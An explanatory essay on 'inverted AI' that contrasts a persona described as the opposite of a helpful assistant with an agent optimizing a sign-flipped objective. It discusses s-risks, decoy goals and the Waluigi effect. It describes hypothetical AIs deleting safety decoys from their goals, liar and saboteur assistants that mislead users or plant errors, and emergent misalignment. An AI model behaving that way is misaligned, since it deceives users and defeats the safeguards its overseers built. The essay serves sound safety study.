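# Two meanings of an inverted AI: the opposite character and the negated objective

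## Objectives, characters and what "the opposite" can mean

An inverted AI is an AI system that turns out to be the opposite of what its makers intended. The term has two meanings. The system can play a character who fits the description "the opposite of a helpful, honest assistant", or it can pursue the intended goal with its sign reversed, so that it works towards whatever outcome its makers rated lowest. The opposite character applies to chatbots, while the reversed sign comes from an older picture of AI, in which engineers write a goal as a formula and a machine carries it out.

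### Value functions and agents that maximize them

A value function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The usual symbol is V, and many writers say "utility function" instead. (In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, "value function" usually means an estimate of the reward still to come. That is a different thing from a rating of outcomes.)

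An agent that maximizes V considers each action open to it and asks how likely each outcome would then be. It multiplies each probability by the value of the outcome, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest total:

choose the action *a* with the highest Σ P(outcome | *a*) × V(outcome)

Suppose V gives 100 to a flourishing future, 0 to a future in which everyone dies quickly, and −1,000 to a future in which everyone lives on in agony. An agent that maximizes V aims for the flourishing future. The negated objective is −V, which gives the same three futures −100, 0 and 1,000. If the same agent maximizes −V, with the same knowledge and planning skill, it aims for the agony. Extinction ranks second under both objectives, so the reversed agent has no particular reason to stop there.

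In the 2010s, writers on advanced AI often imagined engineers composing such a function and loading it into a machine. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, worried about how hard the composing would be. A goal such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible is fairly easy to program, he wrote, while "implement the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer) was far beyond anyone's ability to code. He still wrote candidate goals as formulas. One of them, for the case where the main goal is going tolerably well, reads

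U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

where U₁ scores the main goal, U₂ scores a side goal between 0 and 1, γ sets how much the side goal counts, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the side goal alive when U₁ is zero. With a goal in this form, anyone can point to the place where a stray minus sign would do its damage.

### How a language model comes to play an assistant

Developers build today's chatbots by training a large neural network in stages, not by loading a formula for V. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no special tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes prompting the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George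 W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Much of the text in pretraining is by or about people, and predicting it well requires some model of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, show a base model completing a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. The model ends the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which requires representing what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate personas. A persona's traits are correlated. For example, a person who slips security holes into a customer's code is also more likely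 to be malicious in other ways, and a model trained on enough text about people will make the same inference about a persona. Personas include real people, fictional people, and AI systems from films and novels.

To make a chatbot, developers lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. This works to a degree without further training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful Assistant, before the user's question. Developers now also adjust the network itself, in a phase called post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects one of the model's many personas and refines it. They call this persona the Assistant and use "AI assistants" for the whole products that people use. They credit the general idea to earlier authors and are unsure how complete it is, leaving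 open whether a network might have goals that belong to no persona.

Post-training has several parts. Developers show the model examples of good answers, they train it on tasks with checkable results such as mathematics, and they train it on people's preferences. The training on preferences matters most for this subject, because it contains a score. Human raters, or another AI, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a number such that the preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. In the standard version the gap between two numbers predicts the raters' choice:

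P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point higher, raters should pick it about 73 times in 100. OpenAI's training recipe for InstructGPT became the template. According to Lambert, the developers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the next step.

In that next step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed too far, this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and the training will sooner or later find responses that score well for bad reasons. So developers keep a copy of the model from which training started, the reference model, and charge the new model for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The whole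 objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL term is the average, over responses that the new model itself produces, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model would give a certain response once in a thousand tries and the new model gives it every second time, that response alone adds about 3.1 to the term. The number β sets the price: a large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase the score.

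This objective looks a little like the older picture, since it has a quantity to maximize and a sign in front of it, but r is a rating of a piece of text rather than of whole futures, as V is. It is also only one score among several, and no single number in the training of a leading model in 2026 represents everything the developers want. These models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train a set of specialist models and merge them into one at the end. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

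### Worse than extinction

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, defines a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death", meaning an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, the stock example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. An AI that kills everyone overnight because it has a use for their atoms causes an existential catastrophe, but it would have to do something worse, such as keeping people alive in order to torment them, for the catastrophe to be hyperexistential. A long and agonizing extinction could also qualify, because the definition uses quick extinction as the threshold.

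Hyperexistential risk differs from two related terms. Bostrom's older term, existential risk, covers both the annihilation of intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects that this groups extinction with futures full of suffering, and notes that Bostrom himself has used the phrase "hyper-existential catastrophe". *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines the second term, suffering risk or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. An s-risk need not be hyperexistential. The Center gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Anyone who thinks the happy lives outweigh this vast amount of suffering would still prefer that future to extinction.

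So where the line falls in mixed cases depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering. This weighting hardly matters in the cases most important for inverted AI, such as a universe arranged for torment.

### Two engineers

Imagine a company with a chatbot that works well. It gives two engineers the same request: build the opposite of this assistant.

One engineer writes a description of an assistant who is the opposite of helpful and honest, perhaps with a few lines on tone, and the language model then plays that character. A second engineer instead edits the training code to put a minus sign before the score.

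Now a user asks each system how to sleep better. The described character might recommend a double espresso at midnight, either with a sneer or in the tone of a kindly doctor. Either way, the answer reads as if it came from a recognizable sort of person, and the next answer will probably fit with it. The system with the minus sign gives whatever answer its score rates lowest. That could be dangerous advice, an obscenity or a string of noise, and we can't tell which without knowing what the score rewarded and penalized. The two systems differ more as they become more powerful. If the score is V itself and the system can steer the whole future, it will bring about the worst future within its reach. A character with the same power would still act in character, and it is far from obvious that this would lead to the worst possible future.

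The two methods also differ in how much they leave to interpretation. The opposite of a clever, honest assistant could be a clever liar or a stupid one, and a model given only that description has to fill in the answer from the characters in its training data. Negating the objective leaves nothing to interpret, because it reverses every ranking the score contains, including any that its designers forgot or never noticed.

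### Where each idea came from

The minus-sign scenario came from a more general worry, that an AI with almost the right goal could be worse than one with a random goal. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a forum post from about 2012, argued that "nearly friendly" AIs might be more dangerous than AIs built with no attempt at friendliness. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, called such cases near misses. In one of his examples, the goal refers to human-like beings and is meant to specify good conditions for them, but a programming mistake makes the conditions bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. Yudkowsky gave the simplest version of the worry in 2017, observing that a system that optimizes V is very close, in the space of possible designs, to one that optimizes −V. A later essay on the website Reducing Suffering named the scenario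 SignFlip. The essay calls it a toy example, and hopefully an unrealistic one, but also mentions that its author used to get college physics problems right except for a minus sign.

All of this assumed that someone had written out a goal. The idea of an opposite character came with chatbots, after users found that a prompt describing a smart, honest and helpful person tended to get better answers. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a March 2023 forum essay named after a villainous double in Nintendo's games, claimed that training a model to have a property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. Researchers have since reported emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. Marks and colleagues also explain this as a change of character.

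Sign errors also come up in discussions of trained networks. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum thread, opens by citing a reversed reward at OpenAI as a reason to fear outcomes worse than death. One commenter replied with a distinction that older writing had not needed. If developers train a blank network on the negative of what they meant, it will most likely fail to learn anything. The serious danger would come from inserting an explicit goal into a system that already knows a great deal about the world and then follows that goal literally. The commenter doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

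It remains to ask whether the opposite character or the negated objective is more likely to come out of a trained network, and which of them can lead to outcomes worse than extinction. The more likely one could well not be the one that can lead to such outcomes. A low probability isn't enough reason to dismiss the risk, since Yudkowsky considers these "hyperexistential" outcomes bad enough that even very tiny chances of them are worth avoiding.

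## What a negated value function would seek

An agent that maximizes expected −V behaves exactly like one that minimizes expected V, because the expected value of −V is the negative of the expected value of V. Suppose V assigns −50 to a future in which humanity lives on in subjugation, 0 to extinction and −1,000 to the worst possible suffering. The agent must choose between certain subjugation and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the worst suffering and a 90 percent chance of extinction. The gamble has an expected value of −100 under V, so an agent that maximizes V chooses subjugation and the negated agent takes the gamble.

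Adding a constant to V doesn't change what its minimizer seeks, so removing the negative numbers from V this way doesn't make it safer to negate. If we raise every value by 1,000, so that the worst suffering gets 0 and extinction gets 1,000, the minimizer still aims for the suffering. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same holds for rewards that arrive step by step in a task without end, where a constant shift leaves the best strategies unchanged. If the agent can end the task early, a constant added at every step does matter, because it makes continuing more or less attractive. Multiplying by any positive number also leaves the best strategies unchanged, but multiplying by a negative number reverses the whole ranking.

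### Five outcomes and three scores

What the negated agent seeks therefore depends on what V ranks last and whether V distinguishes among the worst outcomes. The table compares three scores, using made-up numbers. Score (a) is V itself. Score (b) is a version of V that gives extinction and everything worse the single label "dead or worse". Score (c) is for the narrow task of making paperclips and counts them in trillions. Its entries are guesses based on how much office work goes on in each future.

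| Outcome | (a) V | −V | (b) One label | Negated | (c) Paperclips | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 | 5 | −5 |
| Ordinary life | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 5 | −5 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjugation | −50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Worst suffering | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **The negated agent seeks** | | worst suffering | | any of the last three | | extinction |

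The negated agent seeks the worst suffering only if it negates the full V. With the single label, it seeks any outcome that counts as "dead or worse," with no preference among them. It would probably favor whichever of the three it could reach most reliably, which may well be extinction, since no one would be left to reverse it. But it has no reason to avoid the worst outcome, so it would keep people alive in misery if that were slightly easier.

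The paperclip score is dangerous whether or not it is negated. A powerful agent maximizing the original score would pursue an outcome missing from the table, in which everyone is dead and the universe is full of paperclips. If the score were negated, the agent would want no paperclips and might kill everyone to make sure none were made. Neither version rewards or penalizes suffering as such, but Reducing Suffering notes that an AI with an indifferent goal might simulate minds in pain if the computations were useful to it.

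So the more exact V is, the worse its reversal. The same essay applies this to people with unusual moral views. A campaigner who persuades people to care about insects also makes it more likely that a sign error would fill the future with tormented ants and cockroaches. The worst outcome also depends on the moral theory. Classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, has the same lowest point as negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. A "positive utilitarianism" that counted only happiness would rank every world without happiness lowest, so extinction would satisfy its negation as well as torment would. The essay suggests, half-jokingly, that this may be the only good argument for such a view.

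A reversal would also harm some goals more than others. Most futures contain hardly any paperclips compared with the number that could exist, so someone who loves paperclips loses little if an AI minimizes them. Someone who opposes suffering could lose far more if an AI maximizes it. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could contain. Perfect success then removes that millionth, while a reversal adds nearly all the rest. By this calculation, giving an AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good once the chance of a reversal exceeds about one in a million. *Reducing Suffering* calls the calculation simplistic and says that concern for suffering is probably quite positive overall, at least among people who can study such problems. It expresses less confidence about writing that concern explicitly into an AI.

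### One small error away

Yudkowsky remarks that V and −V are neighboring designs in a hypothetical case where developers have written our true value function, V, exactly into an AI but aren't certain the AI will pursue it as intended. In a program of a million lines, the two designs might differ by a single character.

"Close" here means close as a piece of engineering. In behavior the two are as far apart as they can be. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that the obvious way of measuring the distance between two scores, comparing their numbers, can miss this entirely. Multiply every entry of V by a millionth, and no outcome's value differs from its negation by more than 0.002, yet the two rankings are still opposite. Better measures ignore constants and scale. The one that Gleave and colleagues propose strips out differences that can't affect the best strategy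 and then takes the correlation ρ between the two scores:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A score and its negation have a correlation of −1, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. Skalse and colleagues also tried their own distance measure on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. A random score was about 1.38 from the true one, and the negated score was about 1.71 away, the farthest of the four they compared. The order was as expected, but the estimates were noisy. A score equivalent to the original measured about 0.90 away when the distance should have been 0.

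Yudkowsky concedes that being close in design doesn't make an error likely. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, but nobody worries much, and people just try to prevent the errors that would lead there. Yudkowsky thinks we may have to treat ordinary existential catastrophes the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, since most simple goals imply rearranging the universe in a way that merely kills us. For those outcomes, developers can follow Yudkowsky's stricter principle of keeping the design far from any that would produce them, so that a single mistake isn't enough, whatever its cause.

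Human error that could negate a value function is harder to rule out than hardware error. The usual hardware example is a cosmic ray flipping one bit in memory, which error-correcting memory deals with. For human error, *Reducing Suffering* cites the 2016 hack of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide asked whether a warning about Podesta's email account was real, and a colleague who meant to type "illegitimate" typed "legitimate". A gibberish reply would have done no harm. To protect against the equivalent slip in an AI, the essay suggests sanity checks and having independent teams specify the goal separately.

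An AI that knows which outcome V ranks lowest is also vulnerable to threats, even if its objective is never accidentally negated. Another agent that wants something from it can threaten to bring about that outcome, which is the most effective threat available. Several of the proposed repairs are meant to address both threats and reversals, but they don't handle both equally well.

### Flipping part of the function

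A real objective would have many parts, and an error might reverse only one of them. Suppose V is happiness minus suffering, and the values in the table come from 110 − 10 for flourishing, 30 − 20 for ordinary life, 10 − 60 for subjugation, and 0 − 1,000 for the worst suffering. If an error reverses the sign in front of suffering, the agent maximizes happiness *plus* suffering. Flourishing then scores 120 and the worst suffering scores 1,000, so the result is as bad as a complete reversal. If the error instead reverses the sign in front of happiness, every future with anyone in it scores below zero, so the agent seeks extinction, which scores zero.

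Flipping a sign elsewhere in the program is less dangerous. Many learning systems get a bonus for trying new things, and reversing that bonus would probably leave a system that never learns much. Two errors can cancel, so a chess program with a negated score plays normally if its search also looks for the lowest score instead of the highest. We can't say how many signs in a future AI would be dangerous to flip, but the example suggests that the dangerous ones are directly in front of a measure of suffering or in front of the whole objective.

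### A decoy at the bottom

One safeguard against a sign flip is to have the AI's objective rank something harmless as even worse than suffering. Yudkowsky considers the objective U = V + W, where W makes the worst possible thing a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string written on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with such papers, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI would also threaten to make these papers rather than to cause suffering.

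Even on its own terms, this works only for some definitions of W. Suppose the first such paper lowers W by 10,000 and further papers make no difference. The reversed AI prints one sheet, gains 10,000, and can then gain another 1,000 by filling the rest of the universe with torment. To prevent this, the penalty has to grow with the number of sheets, and a given amount of matter and energy has to lower W more when used for paper than when used to cause suffering.

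In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann comes to a similar view about extortion. Baumann's decoy, or "surrogate goal", is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A single sphere may not be enough, because a threatener could raise the stakes by threatening to make the sphere *and* kill someone. If the penalty grows without limit as the sphere gets larger, the threatener can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead.

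The decoy also works only if the error reverses U as a whole. If the error reverses only V, the AI maximizes −V + W, so it avoids printing the paper and seeks the worst suffering. If it reverses only W, the AI maximizes V − W and turns everything, including us, into paper, so adding the decoy creates a new way for an error to cause extinction.

Yudkowsky's own objection is that the AI would remove W. An agent normally wants to keep its goals. In an example from Yudkowsky (2016), *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The decoy is an exception, because the only thing likely to bring about a universe of paper is the fact that U ranks it last. Suppose that a universe of paper scores −10,000 under U and that a reversal has some small probability *p*. If the AI keeps W, its expected loss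 under U is 10,000*p*. If it deletes W, torment becomes the lowest-ranked outcome again, so a reversed AI would produce torment, and the expected loss is 1,000*p*. Deletion therefore looks ten times better to the AI.

Baumann accepts that the modified agent might remove its decoy, or protect it with a second decoy, the second with a third, and so on, but doesn't think this problem is insurmountable. The agent could commit to keeping its current goals, for instance by valuing them for their own sake. It is unclear how to build in such a commitment, and making changes impossible could block good ones that nobody has thought of yet. Bargaining gives an AI further reasons to edit its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an advanced AI might publicly rewrite its objective so that it strongly disvalues giving in to blackmail,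 which would deter blackmailers. Relying on a decoy to stay in place would therefore be risky.

Baumann also proposes two ways around the instability. If the logic above is right, both seem to me better suited to threats than to reversals. One is to keep the decoy dormant until someone makes a threat. But a sign error isn't a threat, so the decoy would stay dormant while the reversed AI pursued the outcomes V ranks lowest. The other uses updateless decision theory, under which an agent picks the best overall policy in advance and sticks to it. Such an agent could treat threats against the sphere as serious without changing its goals. Its actual objective would still be V, though, so a sign error would still turn it into −V.

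Yudkowsky's "patch to the patch" is to have W penalize an event that we don't care about but that would happen at least once by default. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because someone has to prevent the event. W's weight must be small enough that the AI puts only a little effort into prevention and doesn't neglect V, but large enough that the AI would pursue the event rather than suffering if the sign flipped. These requirements conflict unless the AI can prevent the event completely with little effort. If more effort can always make the event less likely, a large weight on W could justify endless effort.

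Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested decoys in language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model's user, for example by promising to spend $100 on hostile advertising. In the decoy version, the threatener promises to burn the $100 instead. A successful decoy makes the model exactly as likely to give in to the decoy threat as to the original. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Training the model on its own answers to the ordinary threats worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a decoy threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh conversation that never mentions decoys.

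The three-step procedure had the mildest side effects. In situations without threats where the model could prevent money from burning, it changed the model's choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. The experiments tested only threats, and used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The procedure wouldn't help against a reversed score, because it translates threats and doesn't change the score.

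A different approach is to look for a utility function that gives good outcomes when maximized and no bad ones when minimized. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether one exists. Baumann quotes an answer from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which is to pick two excellent outcomes, B₁ and B₂, and let U be 1 for B₁, −1 for B₂ and 0 for everything else. Maximizing U gives B₁ and minimizing it gives B₂, at least under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible. But U is 0 for both ordinary life and endless torment, so an agent that fell short of B₁ would have no preference between them. Somebody would also have to describe two excellent worlds in full.

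Armstrong's more practical version keeps a detailed U with values between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by X, a trivial feature that the agent can set to 1 or −1. An agent that maximizes XU sets X to 1, one that minimizes XU sets X to −1, and both then seek the same best world. This protects against a sign reversal of the whole product. It fails if X is stuck at 1 when the reversal happens, because the minimizer must then push U down to 0, the worst world. It also doesn't help if the sign error is inside U, in front of the term for suffering.

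### Leaving out the bottom

Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a complete V. He proposes a "Task AGI", a generally capable system that carries out limited tasks and avoids any impact its operators haven't approved. Avoiding impacts in general also avoids terrible ones, so the system needs no description of the worst possible outcome. Without that information, reversing its objective doesn't identify anything worse than paperclips, even if parts of the objective are deleted first. This is also a reason not to ask an early AI to learn all human values, since anything that is enough to work out V is enough to work out its minimum.

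If the system must learn from examples that people label, Yudkowsky suggests giving death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label, as in score (b) in the table. To guard against extortion, Armstrong has proposed a similar step, cutting V off at a certain level so that nothing below it counts as worse. If the cut is at −50, subjugation and the worst suffering tie for last place, and a reversed agent would have to choose between them. If the cut is at 0, extinction is tied with them too.

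This repair has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. One reader of Yudkowsky's article objected that an AI with a single "bad" label won't choose extinction over something worse if it has to pick one. Similarly, an AI in a hospital could have no reason to let a severely ill patient die, even if the patient begs to. How much this matters depends on how often such choices arise. They might be rare for a system with narrow tasks and human operators, and I guess the repair is worth its drawbacks there. It looks much worse for an AI in charge of the whole future.

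Another reader doubted that anyone could leave out the bottom of the scale, because values are mostly comparisons. To learn whether someone values not being in pain, a system has to compare it with being in pain, so it learns about both. Yudkowsky allows that some simple error might still lead a system with coarse labels to the true V. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about suffering. Developers can keep the distinction between death and worse out of a model's training score, but they can hardly keep it out of the model's knowledge. Keeping it out of the score still helps, because a minus sign acts on the score, and knowledge that the score never refers to doesn't become a goal when the sign changes.

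### What must already be right

A sign error can be worse than extinction only if much else has gone right. A commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argued that the AI would need a correct description of what people value, because otherwise it would use us as fuel and building material. The commenter added that its optimization would also have to work, and that roughly everything would have to be near-perfect "except for that one bit".

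The first condition may be less demanding than this suggests. For its reversal to be horrible, V only has to be accurate about suffering, as in the example of a flipped suffering term, even if it is wrong about art, freedom or friendship. A crude measure might not be accurate even about suffering, and the reversed AI could then maximize some electrical signal that no one experiences as pain. But a V that correctly identifies the worst outcomes but not the best ones would still be dangerous to negate, even though it would be useless for building a good future.

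The optimizer also has to get its skill from something other than the reversed score. The same commenter imagined an AI programmer whose reward has the wrong sign, and expected it to write garbage code and so be mostly harmless. Even a system that is already capable would have to carry out its plans before anyone switched it off.

Finally, a single sign has to determine all of the system's behavior. If the behavior depends on many separate scores and one is reversed, the others still influence it as usual. This condition is easiest to meet in a program with a single explicit score, and reversing such a score has worked in drug-design software. Developers of language models also reverse signs by accident, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, so protection against disaster has to come from the rarity of systems that meet all of these conditions together.

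### Values that refer to their owner

Negating V is unambiguous if V assigns a fixed number to each outcome, but some values don't take that form. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of a person who wants people with similar values to thrive and people with different values to suffer. After negation, the person wants people "similar to me" to suffer. But negation has also changed the person's values, so "me" could mean the person before or after the change.

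If it means the old self, the flipped person turns on former allies. If it means the new self, they turn on anyone who shares the inverted values and count former allies among those who should thrive. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (about the particular people) and the second *de dicto* (about whoever fits the description). A forum discussion, *On my AI fable and the importance of de re de dicto*, raises a related problem about a robot that learns from a person who wants a cookie. The robot could come to want that person to have a cookie, or to want one for itself. The robot's goal can't be negated until someone settles which of these it is.

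The problem affects goals such as "help agents that share my aims", but not the five futures in the table, because none of their values depends on who is doing the valuing. Ngo also thinks some of what looks like an agent's values may really be part of how it makes decisions. For example, people care about revenge partly because a reputation for it deters attacks. A more coherent agent might take revenge only when that reasoning justifies it, and would then stay about as vengeful after its values were negated.

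## What a character described as the opposite is like

"The opposite of a helpful, honest assistant" could describe several characters, because most traits have more than one kind of opposite in ordinary language. The negated objective has no such ambiguity, since −V is fully determined once V gives every outcome a fixed number.

### "Not kind" and "cruel"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) follows Aristotle in distinguishing contradictories from contraries. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" are contradictories, so exactly one is true. Contraries can't both be true, but both can be false. "Kind" and "cruel" are contraries, since someone who walks past a stranger in trouble without noticing is neither. The contradictory of "honest" is "not honest", which covers silence and evasion as well as lies.

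A change of sign is also different, because it gives a single value. If we score kindness from −1 to 1, "not kind" covers every score from −1 to 0, while reversing the sign of 0.8 gives only −0.8.

A statement has only one contradictory, however we word it, but it can have many contraries. The philosopher Peter Geach made this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with "I believe that you're telling the truth". That sentence is false for someone who thinks you're lying, hasn't decided, or has never thought about it. A character described as the opposite of a trusting listener could therefore accuse the speaker of lying, reserve judgment, or pay no attention.

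"Helpful, honest" is also a pair of traits, so strictly speaking an assistant that lacks either one doesn't fit the description. It could be helpful but dishonest, like a ghostwriter who invents references for a grateful customer, or honest but unhelpful, like a clerk who openly refuses to do any work.

People usually read more into a negative than its literal meaning. "I don't like him" normally means active dislike, and "unwise" comes close to "foolish". Aristotle noticed the same thing with questions about pairs. If someone asks whether Coriscus and Callias are at home and the answer is no, the listener concludes that both are out, although the answer would be correct if only one were. A language model that has learned from such usage will presumably take the opposite of a helpful, honest assistant to be both harmful and deceitful. That still leaves many ways to be harmful and deceitful.

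### What stays the same

*Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) reports an observation by the linguist D. A. Cruse that opposites tend to share most of their properties and differ sharply on one dimension. A giant and a dwarf both eat, walk and think, but they differ in height. A pebble is even smaller than a dwarf, but people wouldn't call it the opposite of a giant because it doesn't share those other properties.

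The opposite of a good chatbot should therefore resemble it in many ways. It writes grammatical sentences, knows chemistry and tax law, and understands what the user wants. People don't use "opposite assistant" to mean one that outputs random characters, even though those would be less helpful than any villain's answer.

It isn't always clear which dimension makes two things opposites, as in Cruse's example of city and farm. For an assistant, the dimension could be honesty, obedience, competence or concern for the user, among other things. Some opposites depend on a relationship, such as predator and prey or doctor and patient, and by that standard the opposite of an assistant is the person it assists. In a crowdsourced study, Mohammad and colleagues found marked agreement about which words were opposites, but the level of agreement varied with the kind of opposite, and many pairs fit more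 than one kind.

Competence shows why the choice of dimension matters. In the discussion under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, one commenter described a small network that became incompetent when one of its inputs moved far from its usual range, and offered this as a first step towards an opposite character. Another commenter objected that incompetence isn't the opposite of competence. If skilled good behavior is +Y and equal skill used for a bad end is −Y, then incompetence is 0, halfway between the good assistant and its opposite.

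A description can also make a character less competent by accident. Cleo Nardo's essay gives the example of a prompt in which Jane has an IQ of 9000 and is perfectly honest. Such praise mostly appears in fiction, and often in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes when the plot needs them to. A model that continues the text faithfully will have Jane make such mistakes too. Calling a character "perfectly evil" probably has a similar effect, since the model may continue the text as melodrama, with a villain who gloats and explains the plan.

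### Liar, saboteur, rebel, fool, sadist

Suppose a user asks an AI system to check a tax return that contains one expensive mistake. At least five characters could be called the opposite of an assistant that finds and fixes it.

| Character | Trait reversed | What it does with the tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | honesty | finds the mistake and reports that everything is correct |
| Saboteur | helpfulness | fixes the mistake and adds one that is harder to spot |
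| Rebel | obedience | finds the mistake, and openly refuses to fix it |
| Fool | competence | misses the mistake and "corrects" a figure that was right |
| Sadist | concern for the user | finds the mistake and hints at prison until the user panics |

These characters have little in common. The rebel is honest, and so is the fool, who believes the bad advice it gives. The sadist can be truthful whenever the truth hurts. The liar might mean well and lie to spare the user a bad evening. The saboteur has to be better at tax law than the user, or the user will notice the new mistake.

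The user cannot tell from one request which character is answering, because the liar, the saboteur and the fool all produce a wrong tax return. Their behavior would differ later, since a fool with more power causes more accidents, while a saboteur uses that power to cause larger failures on purpose.

A longer description leaves fewer possible characters. Adding "clever" rules out the fool, and adding "pretends to be loyal" rules out the open rebel. The model still fills in the rest of the character from its training data.

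### A perfect negator would be a poor liar

The opposite of an honest speaker seems at first to be someone who says only false things. Logical negation swaps true and false, so this speaker could be an honest one with "not" added to every answer. If you ask whether a bridge is safe, this speaker says yes when it isn't and no when it is.

If the character always answers yes-or-no questions falsely, a listener who knows this can reverse each answer. Asking whether Paris is in France reveals the rule to a listener who doesn't already know it. Twenty questions are then enough to pick out one item from about a million, as with an honest speaker.

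We can measure this. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be right, and the speaker gives the false answer at random on a share *q* of questions. The information that each answer carries, in bits, is

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Each answer conveys 1 bit when *q* is 0, for the honest speaker, and when *q* is 1, for the negator. This falls to zero when *q* is one half and the answers are no better than coin tosses. A speaker who lies a tenth of the time conveys about 0.53 bits per answer to someone who knows the rate.

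A real liar deceives people better than one who lies at random, by choosing what to lie about. A crooked car dealer may answer nine questions truthfully and lie only about the brakes. The true answers make the false one believable, and the customer, who can't tell which answer to reverse, buys a dangerous car.

Open questions give a liar more options. Asked for the capital of France, a liar would say Lyon or Marseille. These are contraries of the true answer, so even a listener who knows the reply is false learns only that one city isn't the capital. The contradictory, "the capital of France is not Paris", would let that listener work out the true answer at once.

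So the negator more closely matches a change of sign, but the liar is what people mean by the opposite of an honest person. The liar's mix of truth and falsehood also depends on a purpose, such as selling the car, that the word "dishonest" doesn't specify.

### Why the opposite may be close at hand

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* uses the example of Bob, a chatbot whose prompt has him declare that croissants are terrible, to explain why training for a trait might make its opposite easier to elicit. Nardo calls the sincere croissant hater the "luigi" and the secret croissant lover the "waluigi", and says the model starts with a mixture of the two because the text so far fits both. The essay offers three explanations for the effect, which Nardo considers the same explanation in different words.

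People mostly write down rules that somebody is likely to break. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with pink elephants, and a country with a law against motorbike gangs probably has motorbike gangs. If a novel opens with Bob's loyal speech about croissants, many readers will suspect a dictatorship and an uprising by the last chapter. A model that has learned this pattern will also expect rules it has never seen before to be broken.

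Another concerns the length of descriptions. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits with a number attached to each, and gives ChatGPT's profile as roughly polite +0.8, politically liberal +0.4, racist −0.7, smart +0.3 and deceitful −0.2. Nearly all the work of specifying such a character goes into the traits. Politeness is a complicated idea, while its sign takes a single bit. The formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and Nardo's claim is that

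K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

In words, the opposite character is much shorter to describe if you already have the original than if you have to start from nothing.

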